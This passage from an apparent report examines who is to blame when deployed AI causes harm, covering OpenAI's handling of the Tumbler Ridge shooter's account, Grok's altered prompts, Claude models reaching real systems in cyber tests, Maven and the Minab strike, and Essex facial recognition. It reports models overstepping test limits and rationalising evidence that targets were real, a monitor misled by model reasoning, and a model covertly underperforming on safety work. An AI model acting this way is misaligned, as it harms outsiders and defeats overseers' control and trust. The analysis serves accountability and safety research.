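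Reviewers can't learn from mistakes they never hear about. White, Dunn and colleagues cite experiments in which feedback improved people's face matching, and others in which working in groups improved it. They also suggest putting known matches into candidate lists to measure how often reviewers miss them. Adding known false matches in the same way gives a direct estimate of r. If a force adds 200 to the normal workload over a few months and reviewers reject 160, r is about 80%, give or take six percentage points. The force should stop each planted match before anyone acts on it, then show the reviewers which ones they got wrong.

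### The account that OpenAI banned

A company that runs a chat service must also decide when to report a flagged case to the police. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, including five students, in the remote town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. About 25 others were injured, according to police figures in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June and had not told the police.

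OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected the account. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. They banned the account but did not see "credible and imminent planning", which the company's rules required for a referral.

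After police released the killer's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account. The company had a system for catching banned users who come back, but it had missed her. A ban without a referral can therefore leave the police unaware of a person and cause the company to lose track of them if they open a new account.

The requirement that planning be imminent was also a poor fit for this case. The attack came eight months after the ban, so an accurate reviewer in June 2025 might well have concluded that nothing was imminent. Yet police or doctors have the most time to act when an attack is still months away.

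OpenAI has since made its criteria for referring accounts to the police more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the account under the new criteria if it discovered the account today. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds in the automated systems.

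She wrote that the work with experts on the criteria took place "several months" before her letter, so some of the changes may have come before the attack. If so, OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had recently banned under the old ones. Any deployer that lowers its threshold for referral should review its recent bans in this way, starting with the most serious cases.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the review process in place by April 2026. Software flags an account, and trained staff read the conversation in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case to a smaller team for deeper investigation. If that team finds an imminent and credible risk to others, the company notifies the police. Reviewers must still find that the risk is imminent, though they may now infer this from less evidence.

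### The lawsuits and the privacy inquiry

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026. According to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026), the province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders refused. No court has tested this claim. If it is true, the reviewers did their job and the problem was who had the final say, so more flexible criteria would only partly solve it. OpenAI could also let reviewers take disagreements to an independent expert and require managers to record their reasons for overruling reviewers.

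The province also alleges that ChatGPT has a history of validating users in crisis, which would be a fault in the model's behaviour. The conversations could show whether that happened here, but OpenAI refused to give them to the province. Victims and their families have also filed dozens of claims, and OpenAI has asked the US court to dismiss many of them, arguing that British Columbia is the right place for a case about the province's police, mental health care, gun rules and schools.

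The province's privacy commissioner is investigating how ChatGPT used personal information and whether its answers could have influenced the killer's behaviour. The office asked OpenAI for information in February, opened an investigation in June and ordered the company to produce documents in September. OpenAI is challenging that order in court, as The Canadian Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*.

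### What happens as the bar falls

Attacks like this are extremely rare, so if the bar for referrals is lowered, most of the extra referrals will involve people who would never have hurt anyone, even though lowering it seems obviously right after an attack.

Suppose reviewers look at 100,000 flagged accounts a year, and ten of them belong to people who will later attack someone. The table shows three possible thresholds for escalating an account.

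| What the company requires for a referral | Future attackers referred | Other people referred | Share of referrals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A target, a means and a time | 3 | 100 | 2.9% |
| Some signs of a serious plan | 6 | 1,000 | 0.6% |
| Any lasting interest in violence | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |

Suppose also that police visit everyone referred and prevent a third of the attacks they hear about. They then prevent one attack a year with the highest bar, two with the middle bar and three with the lowest. Moving from the highest bar to the middle one prevents one more attack but adds 900 mistaken visits. Moving from the middle bar to the lowest also prevents one more attack but adds another 9,000 mistaken visits.

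Someone who thinks one attack is as bad as 1,000 mistaken visits would choose the middle bar, and someone who thinks it is as bad as 10,000 would choose the lowest. A single attack can kill eight people, so even the second view isn't absurd.

But the police can't investigate 10,000 people as carefully as 1,000. If the extra work cut their success rate from a third to a fifth, the lowest bar would prevent 1.8 attacks a year, fewer than the middle one. Over-reporting can therefore lead to more deaths as well as less privacy.

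The table also leaves out several harms. Staff have to read private conversations before they can dismiss a flag, and many of those conversations will be about fiction, history or the news. A police visit can frighten someone in a mental health crisis, or go badly wrong. People with violent thoughts may stop mentioning them to ChatGPT if they expect the police to come, and then it can't direct them to help. No one knows how large this last effect is, but it would grow as the threshold for escalation fell.

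These objections are strong against the lowest bar but much weaker against the middle one, under which OpenAI would refer about 1,000 of its hundreds of millions of users. On these assumptions, OpenAI was right to move away from requiring a target, a means and a time. Different assumptions could change that conclusion, and OpenAI is in the best position to replace the ones used here with real figures.

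A better investigation can find more future attackers with the same number of mistaken referrals. The company can also take steps short of calling the police. OpenAI may already alert parents when a teenager shows signs of acute distress, and in April it announced a similar feature for adults who choose a trusted contact. Alerting a relative is less intrusive than sending the police, but it could be dangerous if the relative is the target.

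When the company does refer someone to the police, it should send the relevant messages along with its reasons and doubts. Police who receive only a name and a warning may treat the company's suspicion as fact, as the second and third Maryland counties did with Kimberlee Williams. The police should look for independent evidence here too before doing anything more serious than talking to the person.

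### Whether a referral would have prevented the attack

British Columbia argues in its lawsuit that one call to the police could have prevented the shooting. That is possible, but the public evidence isn't enough to tell. The messages remain secret, so outsiders can't judge how alarming they were or whether they gave the police grounds to act. Officers might have visited in June 2025, found nothing illegal and left. They might also have found weapons, or put the shooter in touch with a doctor who changed what happened over the next eight months. Even the full record would leave some doubt about what the police would have done and how she would have responded.

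A referral can be worth making even if it has only a one in three chance of preventing an attack, so uncertainty about the result doesn't excuse a decision not to refer. But that decision has to be judged on what the reviewers could see at the time, and on how it compared with what they saw in other accounts. If hundreds of equally alarming users never hurt anyone, the decision was much harder than it looks now.

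OpenAI's statement that it would refer the account today has the same limitation, since its staff wrote it knowing what the user went on to do. A more informative test would be to have reviewers apply the new criteria to a random sample of the accounts that the company banned for violence in 2025, without knowing what any of the users did later. This would show how many other people OpenAI would now report to the police.

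## Working out whether the model or its settings caused a harm

After an incident, the deployer can usually point to something the model got wrong and the developer to a setting that should have been different, and both can be right. The best way to find out what caused the harm is to run the case again, changing one thing at a time, and see whether the harm still happens.

### Rerunning the case

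1. Define the harm narrowly enough to count it. "Bias" is too vague, but "searches for Black women that returned a stranger" would do.

2. List the settings in force at the time. These include the threshold, the lists, the age of the data, any instructions to the model, the networks it could reach, and how long reviewers had for each case. Logs are a better source than written policies, which staff may not have followed.

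3. Rerun the case with nothing changed. If the harm doesn't recur, the list may be missing something, or the harm may be rare. Chat models can answer the same question differently each time, so they need many reruns. A harm that occurs once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of appearing even once.

4. Keep the model and change the settings, one at a time.

5. Restore the original settings and change the model.

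6. Change both.

The alternatives used for comparison should be ones that somebody could really have chosen at the time, such as the model's previous version, a rival product, or a threshold that similar deployers used. Otherwise the choice of alternative can decide the answer, since every mistake is the model's fault when the alternative is a perfect model, and the deployer's when the alternative is not using the system at all.

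Human review is harder to rerun because the original staff know how the case ended. An investigator can instead mix the same alert in with routine alerts and give them to other reviewers.

### Why shares of blame can mislead

Suppose an incident harmed 100 people, and either a safer setting or a better model would have protected all of them.

| People harmed | Setting in force | Safer setting |
|---|---|---|
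| Model in use | 100 | 0 |
| Better model | 0 | 0 |

If an investigator changes the setting first, that change prevents all 100 harms and leaves none for the better model to prevent, so the setting seems entirely to blame. The model seems entirely to blame if the investigator changes it first.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages the two orders and gives each factor 50%. This split is a poor guide to what to fix, though it may be a reasonable way to divide a bill, because either change alone would still have prevented all 100 harms.

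The size of the problem is easy to calculate. If H is the number of people harmed after each set of changes, then

interaction = H(no change) − H(setting changed) − H(model changed) + H(both changed).

This is the difference between how many harms the safer setting prevents when applied first and how many it prevents when applied second. In the table it is 100. If the four numbers were 100, 60, 70 and 30, it would be zero, because the setting would prevent 40 harms and the model 30 in either order. Percentage shares would then make sense.

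The interaction can also be negative. If the numbers were 100, 100, 100 and 0, either change alone would protect no one, but both together would protect everyone. An investigator who skipped step 6 would wrongly conclude that neither the model nor the setting contributed to the harm.

### Cognitec and Idemia on the same pictures

The National Physical Laboratory tested Cognitec's algorithm and its planned replacement, from Idemia, on the same pictures, so the results can fill a table like the one above. The results for Idemia's algorithm are in the laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025).

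Since the two algorithms' thresholds aren't comparable, the table matches them by their error rates. The lenient setting (thresholds of 0.80 for Cognitec and 2120 for Idemia) allows false results in about 3% of searches for people who aren't in the database. The strict setting (0.90 and 3500) produced no false results in the test.

| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitec | 2.7% false results, 1.0% missed | 0.0% false results, 8.1% missed |
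| Idemia | 3% false results, 0.0% missed | 0.0% false results, 0.0% missed |

The stricter threshold eliminates the false results with either algorithm. With Cognitec, it also makes the police miss another 7.1% of the people they could have found, but with Idemia it causes no additional misses. A stricter threshold only moves along a model's trade-off between false results and missed people, whereas a better model can improve that trade-off.

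Whether the stricter threshold reduces errors depends on the model. In a month with 25,000 searches, half of them for people in the database, it increases Cognitec's errors from 463 to 1,013 but cuts Idemia's from 375 to zero, if both kinds of error count equally.

The answer also depends on what the investigator holds constant. Matching the algorithms by false results guarantees that switching to Idemia won't appear to reduce false results much. If the algorithms are instead matched at a 1% miss rate, the switch cuts false results from 2.7% to zero. The investigator should report both comparisons.

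Whether the model or its settings caused a harm also depends on how the harm is defined. At a threshold where Cognitec returned strangers in 2.7% of all these searches, its rate for Black women was 9.9%. Idemia's rate for Black women was 3.8% at a threshold where its overall rate was 2.0%, and 9.1% where its overall rate was 5.0%. So the Cognitec model was partly responsible for how unevenly the errors fell, even though the police could have reduced the errors with a stricter threshold.

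The threshold matters even with a better model. At a threshold of 1860, Idemia's model returned a false match in 10% of searches for people outside the database, and at 8640 it missed 10% of the people in it. Cognitec's model at 0.85 did better than Idemia's at either threshold, with 0.2% false matches and 2.6% of people missed.

Idemia's perfect results are also unlikely to carry over fully to police work. In the test, the highest score for a wrong match was 3051 and the lowest for a right one was 3981, so any threshold in between separated them. Real searches use poorer pictures and a far larger database, so the two ranges could overlap. The police would then face a trade-off again, though probably an easier one than with Cognitec.

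### Grok's changed instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers users' posts on the social media platform X. On 14 May 2025, it began replying to unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process that morning and made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish its prompts, tighten the review of changes and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

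This explanation is plausible because the odd replies were about one topic, started suddenly and stopped after xAI reversed the change. But xAI didn't name the person or publish the exact wording, so outsiders couldn't rerun the case.

On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler in several posts and called itself "MechaHitler". Four days later, xAI blamed a code update that had changed Grok's instructions for 16 hours, and said the problem was independent of the underlying language model. The company had tested the instructions, and the lines it found responsible told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human.

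xAI had therefore kept the model and changed the settings, as in step 4. That is good evidence that Grok would not have written those posts without the new instructions. But xAI published no results for step 5, in which other models would get the same instructions and the same users' posts. If most of them had been rude without praising Hitler, Grok's training would also have been a cause.

There is some reason to suspect this. The May instruction told Grok to raise a particular topic, which largely determines the answer. The July instructions set only a style, and none of the lines xAI published mentioned Hitler, so more of the content must have come from the model and the posts it was copying. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please", which sounds like a fault in the model.

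Even if changing a setting stops a harm, the setting may not have caused it, since deployers can often use settings to suppress faults in the model. The following week, xAI reported that its new model, Grok 4, sometimes searched the web for Musk's views when users asked for its opinion. The company dealt with this by changing the prompt, but the behavior may still have come from the model's training.

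### The Claude models that reached the internet

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the first three incidents mainly to the test set-up and how people ran it. Six weeks later, after rerunning the cases, the company revised that view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It still considered the misconfiguration the immediate cause and believed that isolating the tests would have prevented the incidents. But it also judged the models' conduct misaligned,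 because they had pursued their task recklessly and explained away evidence in their reasoning that the systems were real.

For the reruns, the researchers went back to a point shortly before a model did harm, edited the information it had and let it continue. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target.

| Change to what Opus 4.7 saw | Reruns in which it accessed the company's system |
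|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| More evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note in its instructions prohibiting access | 0% |

A short note in the instructions would probably have been enough to stop this model. Claude Mythos 5, which was involved in the most worrying incident, was harder to stop. In reruns of one decision point, stronger evidence that it was on the real internet made its reasoning acknowledge that possibility more often (88% of the time, up from about 11%), but it went ahead about as often as before. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before the decision, but only 40% of the time when given three steps earlier.

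The researchers then reran the same situation with different models. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, it held back in about 23% of reruns, compared with about 85% for the later Mythos 5.1 and all of them for Claude Opus 5. But in another of the incidents Opus 5 almost never held back, so testing a replacement model on a single case can make it look safer than it is.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the test, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Anthropic used an automated tester to provoke bad behaviour. The models also acted harmfully only when their reasoning correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. Still, the rates give a rough idea of how the causes interact, assuming isolation would have protected outsiders completely.

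| Runs with severe harm to outsiders | Connected | Isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Isolating the test first removes all 82 percentage points, which leaves nothing to attribute to the model. Changing the model first removes 49 of those points, which makes the model 60% responsible. The company's two verdicts differed in a similar way, although it changed its mind because of new evidence about how the models had reasoned.

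The second verdict is more useful, because internet access is sometimes intentional. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

The model's conduct can itself result from a developer's choice. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without certain exercises meant to teach a model to respect limits, for instance by accepting that a task is impossible. Staff found that version much more usable, and the company suspected that the exercises made the model lazy. It now thinks that dropping them was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's misalignment. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate all four incidents.

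### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two American missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI had contributed, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The headline overstates AI's role, since the officials listed it as one factor among several.

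The AI system was Maven, made by the US company Palantir. It analyses satellite pictures, drone footage and intelligence reports to identify possible targets, and it supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

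The Pentagon had not released the official findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Lawmakers had demanded them in July, and in October Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that officials were holding them back until after the 3 November elections.

Most of the reported factors are deployment choices. Old images, too few staff and too much trust in the software could all lead to a disaster even if Maven processed its data as its makers intended. But the reports don't rule out a fault in the software, and three reruns could help find one.

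The investigators could give Maven the same data with up-to-date images and see whether it still recommended the school. If it didn't, the old images were a cause. They could also give the original data to analysts who didn't know about the strike. If the analysts chose the school too, the data would have misled people as well as software. The investigators could also check whether officers with more time or a recent picture of the site would have rejected the recommendation.

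The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, Maven's recommendation could still have been a cause, because the experiments with face matching found that a computer's answer can sway the person checking it. Investigators would need to know what the person saw, how long they had, and how often people in that job rejected Maven's recommendations.

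### The cheapest place to prevent a harm

The best way to prevent a harm from happening again is sometimes to fix something other than its main cause. Anthropic's models behaved badly, but checking every route to the internet before the tests would have been much cheaper than retraining them.

The comparison depends on how many deployers use the same model. Suppose a deployer expects four incidents a year. A network check that prevents 95% of them for $50,000 a year costs about $13,000 per incident prevented. Retraining the model for $2 million prevents 60% in the first year, which comes to about $830,000 per incident, so the network check is clearly the better choice. But if 100 deployers with the same problem use the model, one round of retraining protects them all, and its cost falls to about $8,000 per incident.

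Developers should therefore fix faults that recur across many deployments, even when each deployer could have avoided the harm. Deployers shouldn't wait for the fix, since retraining takes time and in this example would still leave 40% of the incidents.

Some settings are very easy to change. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it treated everything as simulated after reading the model's written reasoning. When the researchers hid the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. Changing what the monitor reads could help stop another break-in, although the monitor didn't cause this one and Anthropic wasn't running it on that test.

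The same approach can justify a precaution before anyone knows what was to blame. Having a second analyst spend ten minutes comparing each of the 13,500 targets in Iran with a recent picture would have taken 2,250 hours, a little more than one person's working year. Recent pictures may not exist for every site, and some strikes are too urgent to delay. But for fixed targets chosen in advance, the check would be worth the time whether the fault at Minab lay with Maven, the old images or the people who approved the strike.

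## Testing the deployment as well as the model

Rerunning a case explains a harm after it happens. Tests can catch some harms beforehand, but people who work on AI safety disagree about how much a test of the model alone can reveal.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

Before releasing a chat model, AI companies usually have people attack it to find weaknesses, and train it to refuse dangerous requests. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that this work can achieve only so much against misuse:

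1. Whether an output does harm depends on its context. A phishing email is an ordinary email that asks the reader to click a link, and the malicious part is the web page behind the link.

2. The model lacks that context. Someone planning a phishing attack can ask for the email without mentioning the page.

3. A model that can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones has to treat them alike. It can refuse to write persuasive emails for anyone, including marketers, or it can write them for everyone, including fraudsters.

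They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. Email scanners and lists of blocked websites catch phishing whether a person or an AI wrote the message. A company that hosts its own model can also review all of an account's requests, which together reveal more about the user's intentions than any single request.

The same problem arises in other fields. Most questions that someone making a bioweapon would ask are about ordinary biology. Even a model that summarises news stories accurately could be useful to propagandists. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

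The third step is the weakest, because treating all requests alike is sometimes acceptable. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as an exception to their argument. A reader pointed out that the model can't verify consent. They agreed, but added that many developers sensibly refuse to generate any nudes. Refusing a harmless request for a nude does little harm, whereas refusing every request for an email would make the model useless for much office work. A model's lack of context therefore increases the drawbacks of safety training, but doesn't always make them unacceptable.

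The second step is also weaker than it was in 2024. An AI agent that builds a whole phishing campaign has access to both the email and the fake login page, although an attacker can still split the work between several accounts. Deployers can also supply some of the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that companies verify users' identities before giving them answers that could help or harm people. The proposal is still high-level, and a verified user may lie about their purpose or lose their password, but it would let a company give a biologist at a known laboratory a different answer than it gives an anonymous stranger.

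In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe replied that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system around it or the place where people use it, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. Despite their title, Narayanan and Kapoor don't rule out safety measures in the model. They limit their argument mainly to misuse, say it applies less strongly to accidents and bias, and accept that models should refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, which is harmful in any context. They still disagree with O'Keefe about whether to presume that defences belong outside the model. O'Keefe's case-by-case approach seems better, since the right place for a defence depends on the drawbacks of putting it there, as the example of the nudes shows.

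### What a model test can do for everyone

One model can serve thousands of deployers, most of whom are unlikely to find its rarer faults. If a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations, a company that tests its chatbot on 10,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. But if 1,000 companies each have 10,000 conversations with customers, the fault will appear about 100 times. The developer could run 300,000 test conversations before release and have about a 95% chance of finding it.

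Testing before release matters most when the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Anyone who downloads them can deploy the model without safeguards. The remaining defences are what the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls societal safeguards, such as controls on physical materials and supply chains.

Narayanan and Kapoor would judge such a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software vulnerabilities but substantial for making sexual images of people without their consent. The judgement about software vulnerabilities needs redoing, because models have since broken into real organisations' systems during tests.

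Some harms also come from the model's own conduct. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the models continued despite evidence that their targets were real. More context would not have been enough, so the second step of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't cover these cases. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. A deployer who checked only whether the finished work looked plausible could easily miss such behaviour, while a developer can give the model matched tasks and compare the results.

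Narayanan and Kapoor also want to change the goal of attacking a model in tests. They think testers should assume that people can misuse the model and find out what new things attackers can do with it, so that others have time to prepare. They would give this job to outsiders, because a developer that turns its own model into a powerful hacking tool may be unable to stop others from doing the same, and would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing something dangerous.

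### From the model to its surroundings

Engineers who work on aircraft and medical devices have long tested safety in the setting where a system will be used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this downstream safety and contrasts it with the upstream tests that AI developers run on a model's general capabilities. It gives the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so it needs a limit on its force. In a factory, the people most at risk may be maintenance workers, who need a reliable way to switch the robot off before they approach it.

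The two traditions also expect very different failure rates. Downstream targets may be one unsafe failure in a million operations or fewer, while attempts to get round a chat model's safety training have succeeded tens of percent of the time in developers' tests. McDermid and colleagues point out that whether such a rate is acceptable depends on what the model is for. If the worst result is a rude poem, the model doesn't need to be as reliable as an aircraft engine.

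They propose connecting the two kinds of test. The developer would report the general ways a model fails, and the deployer would work out what each failure could lead to in a particular place. For example, models often do worse on data unlike their training data, so the maker of a self-driving car trained in France would need to check which German road signs look different, which look the same but mean something else, and whether either could send the car the wrong way. Testing a part for every possible use is much harder than testing it for one. One of the three had advised on an electric car motor that could drive one wheel or a whole axle, and found that covering all its possible uses was more complex than analysing one actual design.

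McDermid and colleagues also warn against protecting a model with another model that shares its weaknesses. Two models trained on the same data may fail on the same cases. If two filters each miss 10% of harmful messages, 1% get through both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% get through when they miss exactly the same messages. A deployer can find out how much the failures overlap only by testing the filters together.

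Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already proposed three layers of testing in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). The first covers what the system can do, the second what happens when people use it, and the third its effects on society. They wrote about systems that generate text, images and sound, but the layers also suit police facial recognition. A force would test whether the software recognises faces, what officers do after an alert, and whether the cameras reduce crime or damage trust. Good results in one layer don't guarantee good results in the next. Big Brother Watch says a Cambridge study of facial recognition in Essex found no noticeable effect on crime, although the cameras there have led to many arrests.

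### Two tests of the software used in Essex

Essex Police has used live facial recognition since August 2024, with software from the Israeli company Corsight and a threshold of 55. According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, critics found that the force's equality assessment relied on tests of different software used by other forces. Essex later commissioned two tests of its own, which measured the same things at the same threshold but got very different results.

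The first was a field study by two Cambridge researchers, Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey. In February 2025, they had 188 actors walk past cameras on police vans during live deployments in Chelmsford, according to Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. The second was the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The laboratory ran Corsight's software on recordings of the 401 volunteers from its Cognitec test, who had each walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about ten times in 2022.

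| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| People | 188 actors | 401 volunteers |
| Cameras | Essex Police vans, live | Recordings from London and Cardiff |
| Found when on the list | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Men compared with women | Men found more often | 90.3% and 88.4% |
| Black people compared with white people | About 10 points higher | 90.8% and 87.6% |
| Significant difference by ethnicity | Yes | No |

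The 50.7% comes from Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Essex restarted its deployments in April 2026, and the next 22 deployments produced 173 alerts, apparently all correct. The software would have missed about 20 other listed people who passed if its hit rate is 89%, and about 170 if it is 51%.

To measure false alerts, the laboratory compared the volunteers with about 180,000 custody photographs of other people. That list is far larger than any force's live watchlist, but its size makes false alerts common enough to count. The laboratory then divided the rates by 10 and by 100 to estimate them for lists of 18,000 and 1,800. At a threshold of 55, the false alert rate was 0.17% with the full list and an estimated one in about 57,000 faces with a list of 1,800.

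| Group | Found at 55 | False alerts at 55 | False alerts at 50 | False alerts at 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 89.2% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75% |
| Asian men | 92.4% | 0.22% | 0.44% | 0.67% |
| Black women | 87.8% | 0.83% | 2.67% | 5.02% |
| Black men | 94.3% | 0.20% | 0.59% | 1.76% |
| White women | 88.8% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| White men | 86.5% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.23% |

These false alert rates are for the list of 180,000. The length of the list can also change whether the software is judged biased. At a threshold of 50, the laboratory judged it inequitable with a list of 18,000 people but equitable with a list of 1,800. The model, the threshold and the ratio between the groups' false alert rates were the same, but with the shorter list the rate for Black women fell from about one in 370 to one in 3,700, below the College of Policing's suggested limit of one in 1,000.

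### Why the results differ

The laboratory's test was easier in some ways. It compared each volunteer with a clear, front-facing portrait taken the same day, while a real watchlist may contain a custody photograph several years old. The organisers also asked volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera.

The hit rate in the laboratory's test also varied by location, from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus. That range was wider than the difference between any two ethnic and gender groups. But even 84% is far above the Cambridge figure, so a bad day probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The Essex cameras, their lenses or their settings may have been at fault, or the two teams may have tested different versions of the software.

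The county's data ethics committee sensibly advised the force to bring the two teams together to work out why their results differed (*Data Ethics Committee minutes*, 2025, from ecda, a public data partnership in Essex). If any of the Cambridge footage still exists, the laboratory could run it through the version of the software it tested. A hit rate near 90% would point to the software or its configuration in the vans, and one near 50% would point to the cameras, the street or the pictures on the watchlist.

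The results on ethnicity conflict less than they seem to, because a result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that two groups have equal rates. In the laboratory's trial, the software found Black men 7.8 percentage points more often than white men. Given the standard errors, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 13 points, although these were the highest and lowest of six groups, and choosing them for comparison exaggerates the gap. The laboratory's statistical test compared all six groups at once and found no significant difference. The laboratory also noted that more Black volunteers than usual attended on the day at Piccadilly Circus, when the software did best for everyone, which explains some of the difference.

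A higher hit rate for Black people means that a white person on the watchlist is more likely to walk past unnoticed than a Black person on it. This is a different problem from a higher false alert rate. Bland told Wilding and Booth that the difference in hit rates warranted further investigation.

There is also some evidence of unequal false alerts, although Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the force's explanation of the results, says that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. Wilding and Booth report that four of the six people misidentified in the Cambridge study were Black, although only about a quarter of the actors were, and that the researchers thought this was unlikely to be due to chance alone. If everyone had faced the same risk, the chance of four or more of the six being Black would have been about 4%. The laboratory found significant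 differences at 50 and below but not at 55, where only three people caused false alerts, too few to reveal a difference.

For Essex, the Cambridge study probably gives the better estimate of how many listed people the cameras miss, because it used the force's own vans. The laboratory's test gives the better estimate of how often innocent groups set off false alerts, because it involved more people and a much longer list.

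### What Essex Police changed

The force had four false alerts in its first 76 deployments, during which the cameras scanned about 2.6 million faces. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), written by the officer who authorises the deployments, describes each false alert.

| Date | Picture on the watchlist | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2024 | A thumbnail | Too few pixels |
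| 18 August 2025 | A 1.9 KB file | The system should have rejected it |
| 23 August 2025 | A 9 KB file of reasonable quality | Similar faces, with a score of 55.19 |
| 26 August 2025 | A 216 KB side view of a missing child | Similar faces, with a score of 75.46 |

After the first mistake, Corsight reconfigured the software to reject poor pictures, but ten months later it accepted an even worse one. Testing the first fix with a few thumbnails might have shown that it was unreliable.

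The last case is more troubling, because the laboratory test produced no false alerts above a score of 61, even with 180,000 photographs on the watchlist. But all those photographs were taken from the front. A side view on a much shorter list produced a false match at 75, so no threshold in the laboratory's results would have prevented it. Essex Police says on its website that poor-quality images caused all four false alerts. A side view is a poor image for matching, but a rule about file size would not have rejected this image.

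The force stopped its deployments that day. Jennings attributes the pause to the false alerts, while the force later attributed it to the Cambridge study. Both may have contributed. Staff then raised the minimum face size for matching from 50 to 60 pixels and set a minimum width of 100 pixels for faces on the watchlist. Corsight said it had reduced the difference in hit rates between groups. If the force now uses that updated algorithm, neither published test covers it.

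The threshold stayed at 55, although the Cambridge researchers had suggested lowering it. The police's chief scientific adviser, Paul Taylor, advised against going above 55, because the cameras would miss more offenders, and against going below 50 without an exceptional need. He thought 51 was possible but not clearly worthwhile. According to the laboratory's results, the cameras would find another 1.7% of listed people at 51, and the false alert rate would rise by 0.23 percentage points.

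But the 0.23 points apply to a list of 180,000, and the lists in Essex have about 2,000 people. Essex scanned 353,000 faces in its first 22 deployments after the restart. For that many faces and a list that short, the change would add about nine false alerts and three correct ones, so on those figures Taylor was right.

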